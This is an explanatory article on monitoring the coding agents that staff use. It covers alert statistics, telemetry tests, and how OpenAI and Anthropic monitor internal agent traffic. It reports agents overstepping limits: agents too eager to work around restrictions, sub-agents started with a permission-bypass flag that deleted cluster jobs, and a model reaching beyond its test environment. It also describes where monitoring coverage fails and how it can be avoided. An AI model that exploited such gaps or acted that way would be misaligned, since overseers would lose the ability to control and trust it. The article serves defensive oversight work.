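A second signal can help a great deal if it is rare among honest people. One such signal might be an upload to a storage account the firm doesn't own. Suppose it appears for 80% of malicious users and 1% of innocent ones. Among the 400 bypass users, it would flag on average 1.6 of the two thieves and about 4 of the 398 others, so about 29% of the alerts would be correct.

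In general, the chance that an alert is right is:

**P = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

Here b is the share of malicious people in the group, d is the share of them the signal catches, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. With b = 0.005, d = 0.8 and f = 0.01, P is about 0.29.

In this calculation, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more thieves. If the signal caught every thief instead of 80%, the share of correct alerts would rise only to about 33%. If it wrongly flagged half as many honest people, the share would rise to about 45%. A firm improving its alerts should usually start by filtering out harmless cases, for instance by listing the storage accounts its teams use legitimately.

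The 29% figure also depends on the 1% rate holding among people who use bypass mode. Developers who skip prompts may also be more likely to upload files to unusual places, because both save time. If 3% of innocent bypass users triggered the second signal, only about 12% of alerts would be right. Signals that tend to occur together provide less evidence than independent ones.

Requiring both signals also misses thieves who never use bypass mode, since an insider can approve the prompts instead. Suppose two more thieves work this way. An alert on the upload alone, across all 2,000 developers, would flag on average 3.2 of the four thieves and about 20 innocent people, so about 14% of alerts would be right. The combined alert is right twice as often but catches on average only 1.6 of the four. A firm that can investigate 23 people a month should probably alert on the upload alone.

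### Choosing a threshold

The second signal will usually have a threshold, such as an upload size. This table shows the results that three thresholds might give for the 400 bypass users.

| Rule | Thieves flagged, of 2 | Innocent people flagged, of 398 | Alerts that are right |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Bypass mode alone | 2.0 | 398 | 0.5% |
| Plus any upload to an unfamiliar account | 1.9 | 19.9 | 9% |
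| Plus a large upload | 1.6 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Plus a large upload of customer data | 1.0 | 0.4 | 72% |

The strictest rule's alerts are right most often, but it misses half the thieves, so the best rule depends on what the firm does with an alert. If 9% of alerts are right, that is enough to justify ten minutes of checking records, but even 72% is too low to justify suspending someone.

Some signals can also wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes detection useless, and it proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting makes more sense for a gap in exported telemetry, which may end when a laptop reconnects, than for an upload of customer data. A firm could wait a day after a small gap and raise an alert only if telemetry from a new session is also missing.

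The share of innocent people flagged also depends on the period covered. If a random 1% of them trigger the rule each week, regardless of who triggered it before, about 41% will trigger it at least once in a year. In practice, though, the same few people will probably trigger it repeatedly, and reviewers can use a note explaining a person's first alert to close the later ones.

A firm can measure the false alarm rate fairly well by running the rule over last quarter's logs and counting the alerts. It can hardly measure the catch rate, because it has few proven thieves to test against, and the known cases leave out anyone who wasn't caught. At a real firm, the 80% in the example would be a guess, so it is better to compare several guesses than to rely on one.

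ODNI tells agencies to use a combination of triggers, its word for such rules, and to review periodically whether they work. It also wants an agency's insider-threat office to approve them in consultation with lawyers and civil liberties and privacy officials. Private firms would benefit from doing the same, especially in countries where monitoring needs a works council's consent.

### Asking before accusing

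At 29%, about four of the five or six people who triggered the alerts have done nothing wrong. ODNI requires agencies to have guidance for assessing an anomaly before they take any adverse action against the user. For a coding agent, that assessment can be short.

The analyst first rules out the ordinary causes in the table of missing sessions, which doesn't require anyone's cooperation. The analyst then saves copies of the relevant logs and, where the law allows, of the transcript on the laptop. This comes before any questions because being asked may prompt a guilty person to delete evidence. Someone can then ask neutrally, "Your agent's events stopped reaching us on Tuesday. Did anything change?"

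An honest developer can often explain a gap in telemetry in a minute, and the firm can check the explanation against its records. If Nora says she switched the export off to test a collector, the collector should hold the events from that afternoon. A developer may lie, but an explanation that the records contradict is better evidence than the original gap.

If customer data seems to be leaving, the firm should block the transfer without waiting for an answer. Blocking it protects the customers and doesn't require deciding who is to blame. It may also help Nora, if a planted instruction or someone who stole her password caused the upload.

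### Test sessions

A firm can also find gaps before it needs the logs by running a test session. Someone uses a known account at a known time, types a harmless but distinctive request, and checks whether it reaches the log store. For Claude Code, Anthropic says to look for the metric `claude_code.session.count`, which a new session sends at startup, or for the prompt event if the firm exports only events. A firm that exports both should check both, because either export can fail while the other keeps working.

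The tests should cover each place where developers work, including Windows and Mac laptops, home connections and cloud sessions. Running a test after every update to the agent, the policy or the collector would catch many faults on the day they begin. The tester should also record how long each event takes to arrive, since a delayed event delays any alert that depends on it.

A few successful tests don't establish high coverage. If the export captured a random 94% of sessions, 20 test sessions would all arrive about 29% of the time, and 50 would all arrive less than 5% of the time. Gaps also cluster on particular machines, so tests from the security team's laptops can succeed every week while an old client in another office sends nothing. Tests are useful for detecting breakage, but the comparison with the provider's count is a better measure of coverage.

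MITRE ATT&CK's *Host Status* (2021) recommends alerts on missing telemetry to find faults and tampering. Such an alert needs its own test, because nobody can tell whether it works while everything is reporting normally. The team can turn the export off on a test laptop, run an ordinary session, and see whether the comparison with the provider's count reveals the gap and how long that takes. It can then send a dummy file to an outside account that the firm controls and check that an analyst receives the alert. DTEX likewise advises testing and tuning its detections before a firm deploys them widely.

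Someone outside the team that runs the log store should schedule these tests and keep the results. The team's administrators can create gaps as well as find them, and if they ran the tests, they would know which sessions were tests.

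## How AI laboratories monitor their own staff's agents

The companies that make coding agents also use them, and their staff can reach more valuable things than Nora's customer table. An engineer's agent at an AI laboratory may have access to training code, unreleased models, and model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards, and the laboratory could not take the copy back. Anthropic had an unreleased model by July 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, explains that Anthropic calls it Model 2, considers it somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model, and keeps it for internal use.

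Nora's firm mainly worries about people who misuse data, but OpenAI and Anthropic built their monitors to catch misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. An agent that faithfully does what a dishonest engineer asks is not misaligned in that sense, so the monitor might not flag the session. If the monitor reads whole conversations, including the engineer's request, a laboratory could tell it to look for theft as well.

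### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that a model reviews 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The reviewing model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The system sends the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions, but no real cases of sabotage or scheming. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was not monitored, and OpenAI was working to close that gap.

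Thirty minutes is quick for an investigation but too slow to stop a transfer like the one in DTEX's second simulation, where the agent archived and sent files in 10 minutes. OpenAI therefore also needs limits that take effect immediately, and its Codex requirements provide some. But OpenAI lets these requirements differ by team and environment, and they govern only Codex. A harness that an engineer built would not apply them, so it could lack both the monitor and the enforced sandbox.

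The 99.9% is a share of traffic, not of people. Suppose a laboratory's 2,000 engineers run a million agent sessions a month (these figures are invented). The uncovered 0.1% is 1,000 sessions, which, spread evenly, is one session per engineer every two months. If all 1,000 come from five researchers who built their own tools, that is 200 sessions each, and perhaps all of their agent use. If the laboratory measures traffic by the amount of text, a very short session barely affects the percentage, but it can be enough to copy a file.

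The figure also depends on where OpenAI counts agent activity. A laboratory's staff normally send requests for its own models to its own servers, which gives it an advantage over Nora's firm. If OpenAI counts requests there, its total includes those from home-made harnesses. OpenAI can estimate the size of its custom setups, which suggests that it counts at least some of them. But if a laboratory counted only the sessions that its standard tools report, other harnesses would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and the coverage figure would be the same however many there were.

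Even a count at the servers would miss an engineer who used another company's model or ran a copy of a model directly on a research cluster (a group of linked computers). Like Nora's firm, the laboratory can check for this by comparing its total with another source, such as the cluster's job records or the network log.

A small gap in coverage matters much more if people can choose to work in it. Suppose that 20 of the million sessions are harmful. If harmful sessions are no more likely than others to be unmonitored, the monitor will almost certainly cover all 20. If the people responsible prefer unmonitored setups and run half of the 20 there, it will cover only ten, although overall coverage is still 99.9%. About one in 100 of the uncovered sessions would then be harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of the covered ones.

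OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported themselves. This is a reasonable check on whether it notices careless agents, but an engineer who meant harm would be unlikely to report the session. A more useful safeguard would be a rule on who may use a custom setup. Some researchers surely need one. The laboratory could require a colleague's approval and an end date, and keep custom setups off machines that hold model weights.

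### Sampling at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic described automatic offline monitoring of its staff's Claude Code use, in which a model reads sessions after they happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a longer appendix on monitoring, including a part on the monitoring's "important limitations". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors check.

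| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
| :--- | :--- | ---: |
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | The model's output | All |
| Output with extended reasoning that shows tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic that shows tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
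| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A further stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers. About half the text from agent harnesses at some point reaches the monitor that reads both input and output.

Anthropic's percentages are more informative than OpenAI's, though they look much worse, because they separate kinds of traffic and show that coverage depends on which tool an employee picks. Suppose a session makes ten tool calls with significant effects, and Anthropic samples each one separately. The monitor that reads input and output would check at least one of them about 94% of the time in a common coding agent, but only about 2% of the time in another tool. The monitor that reads only output might still catch the session, but it wouldn't read the employee's request.

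Sampling by tool makes sense for catching misaligned models, because most agent work happens in the common tools. For catching insiders, it would be better to sample by what a session can access, so that any agent near the model weights gets full review whatever harness it runs in.

Sampling is also different from logging. An investigator can later read a session that Anthropic's monitor skipped, but only if Anthropic logged it.

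### An unlogged employee

Anthropic disclosed a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring didn't cover it. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, Claude Code's flag for bypassing permission checks, and the monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents either. One of them deleted many jobs on the cluster. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out because of the deletion.

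Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident and that the agent meant to clear away its own jobs and no others, but the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record of the session. Nora's firm is in the same position when her prompts and the export are both off, though the machines in Anthropic's case were among its most sensitive. The employee does not seem to have intended any harm, or even to have chosen the bypass flag.

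The gap in logging began with one person and spread to every agent that the first agent started. It would have been closed if the cluster had blocked all agents without logging, regardless of who started them. Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. In August, however, it acknowledged that offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

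Anthropic made further changes within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, reports that offline monitoring now covers "most other forms" of its internal use of frontier agents, but gives no percentage. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which would address the kind of mistake made in the cluster incident. Whether the controls would also stop an employee who did this on purpose depends on whether employees can change them, as with the managed settings on Nora's laptop.

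### An exemption for 50,000 people

Exemptions can also cover a whole category of users. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of its human-feedback vendors, outside firms whose workers help train its models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The traffic carried an "internal use" flag, as thezvi reports. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

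These were chats rather than coding sessions, but any company with agents could have the same fault. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they flagged, so nobody could have noticed a rise or fall in alarms. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, though, and later checked them with another model. Excluding Anthropic's own safety tests, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

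A company can avoid the worst of this by putting each control on a separate switch from its log and giving every exemption an expiry date. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's main worry about the episode is that there may be other mistakes like it.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors also gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was keeping from general release, by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The model was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights.

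### Who can reach the weights

Anthropic relies less on monitoring to protect its model weights. It lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone gets access, limits on how fast data can leave, and hourly sign-ins for privileged cloud accounts. Requiring two people fixes the weakness in Nora's permission prompt, which she answers herself. Weight files are very large, so with a limit on outgoing data, copying them would take long enough to give the security team a chance to notice.

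Since April 2026 Anthropic has also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. All these limits apply whether or not anyone is monitoring an employee's agent, so they protect against insiders better than a higher sampling rate would.

Anthropic designed its protections to withstand cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use unknown software flaws, so it does not claim that its controls would stop a determined and skilled employee. It says that no frontier AI developer currently meets the standard of withstanding these excluded attackers. It has also withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls.

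### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version of the August report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is sensible, but outsiders can't tell from the public version whether an ordinary employee could turn the monitoring off, or whether doing so would leave a trace. Someone independent has to read the full version to check both points.

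In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review can show whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its account of its monitoring, but not whether that account is complete.

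Anthropic's report covered the period to mid-July, so the reviewers assessed the system as it was before the extension Anthropic announced at the end of August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after seeing its comments.

Testing a monitoring system probably reveals more than reading about it. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

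METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The review covered AI that speeds up AI research, not monitoring, but the same terms would suit an audit of who is exempt from monitoring, because readers would at least know that something was missing.

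Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could also ask for an outside review of the risk report, but according to thezvi it hasn't done so.

### The White House accord

The laboratories chose most of these measures themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployments, which include agents that staff use inside the company.

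On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a wider but voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

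The administration and the companies have since set dates for this. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to do the following:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

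The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints the accord's commitments, none of which mentions logs that employees can turn off. The commitments concern how models behave, including that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording would not cover an engineer who uses an obedient agent to copy training code, though an auditor might still want to examine such a case.

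The companies' promise that comes closest to covering employee logging is to have the auditor check whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". If an engineer switched off monitoring against company rules, the monitoring would clearly fail that test. If the company had exempted the engineer, the monitoring would be working as intended, and the auditor might have nothing to report. Which case applies to Anthropic's unlogged employee depends on why the company wasn't logging that person.

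The auditors also may not check the same things. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they have no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One auditor might count the sessions that reach the monitor, and another might only read the policy.

The minimum standards due in January would be a good place to deal with exemptions. They could require each company to measure coverage against a count that its staff can't influence, and to report the coverage figure to the board committee with a list of exempt people and setups. They could also require a second person to approve each exemption. None of this would require a company to publish its weak points.

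OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on their monitoring voluntarily, and the accord doesn't require Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to do the same. Meta has disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, but an incident report doesn't show what share of its staff's agent use the company monitors. Even having an internal team could be a change for xAI. Thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

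The companies also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn their commitments into law as the technology develops. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' standards are due.
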